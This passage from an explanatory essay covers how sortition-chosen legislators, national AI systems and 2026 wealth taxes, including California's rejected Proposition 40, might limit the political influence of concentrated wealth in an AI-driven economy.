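Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lot, which would weaken the link between money and office because these members would have no campaigns to fund. On average, only one in 100 of them would belong to the richest 1 percent. Companies could still lobby or bribe them in office, and they would have less experience than elected legislators and would not have to face voters. Carvalho would accept these drawbacks if AI can supply expertise and the main problem is protecting citizens from a narrow elite.

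Recent citizens' assemblies suggest that what they achieve depends heavily on their members' power. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens unchanged, but then rejected or weakened many. Carvalho's legislators would have votes of their own, rather than only making recommendations.

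His proposal for national AI systems addresses the balance of power between countries. A country with its own models would be harder for a foreign company to threaten, and could tax more of the income from AI at home. But many of these projects, including Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, use Nvidia chips, so they replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. They could also weaken citizens, since a government that controlled its own AI would need less help from foreign companies and from its own people.

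### Wealth taxes in 2026

Wealth taxes target the fortunes that give owners instrumental influence, and American politicians proposed several in 2026. CBS News' *As wealth taxes gain traction, Warren proposes levy on the ultra-rich* describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill for a yearly tax of 2 percent on household wealth above $50 million, with another 1 percent for billionaires. The bill also includes a 40 percent exit tax to discourage rich people from giving up their citizenship. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, by Sanders and Khanna, would tax billionaires' wealth at 5 percent a year and use part of the money to pay $3,000 to each person in households earning $150,000 or less.

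The effect of such taxes depends on the return owners earn. The table shows what happens to a $10 billion fortune if its owner reinvests everything left after the tax. It leaves out the lower rates on the first part of the fortune.

| Annual tax on wealth | After 20 years at an 8% return | After 20 years at a 25% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47 billion | $867 billion |
| 3% | $25 billion | $472 billion |
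| 5% | $17 billion | $311 billion |

With returns of 8 percent, the higher tax would prevent most of the fortune's growth. If automation raised returns to 25 percent, the fortune would still grow about thirtyfold. Legislators would have to raise the rate as returns rose, and owners would have more money to resist each increase. Heavier taxes could also discourage investment. Dorrell cites a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain reduced households' total income by more than twice the revenue it raised.

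A wealth tax could also reduce an owner's control of a company, though slowly. If Zuckerberg paid a 5 percent tax on his Meta stake by selling 5 percent of his shares each year, he would lose his voting majority after about eight years, or about thirteen with a 3 percent tax. Anthropic's founders would keep the votes attached to their special share no matter how much tax they paid.

The most important vote on such a tax was in California in November 2026, when voters rejected Proposition 40. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on residents with more than $1 billion, mostly to fund health care. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. According to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*, a Stanford study estimated that it would raise only about $30 billion and found that billionaires leaving the state had already removed about 30 percent of the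 wealth that could have been taxed.

About 52 percent of California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires, and opponents spent ten times as much as supporters, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* reports that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave just over $100 million to a group opposing it. One committee raised more than $333 million. Even if the tax had brought in only $30 billion, the committee raised about one cent for every dollar of that revenue.

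The spending may have decided such a close vote, but opponents also had the support of the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and its largest teachers' union. Voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million in the same election, after much cheaper campaigns. Californians also extended a tax on high incomes. They may have been more willing to tax income than wealth, or more worried that billionaires would leave.

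Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. Legislators cannot repeal it, so supporters of a wealth tax would have to win another statewide vote. The ban would protect future rich people even if the billionaires who paid for the campaign lost their fortunes.
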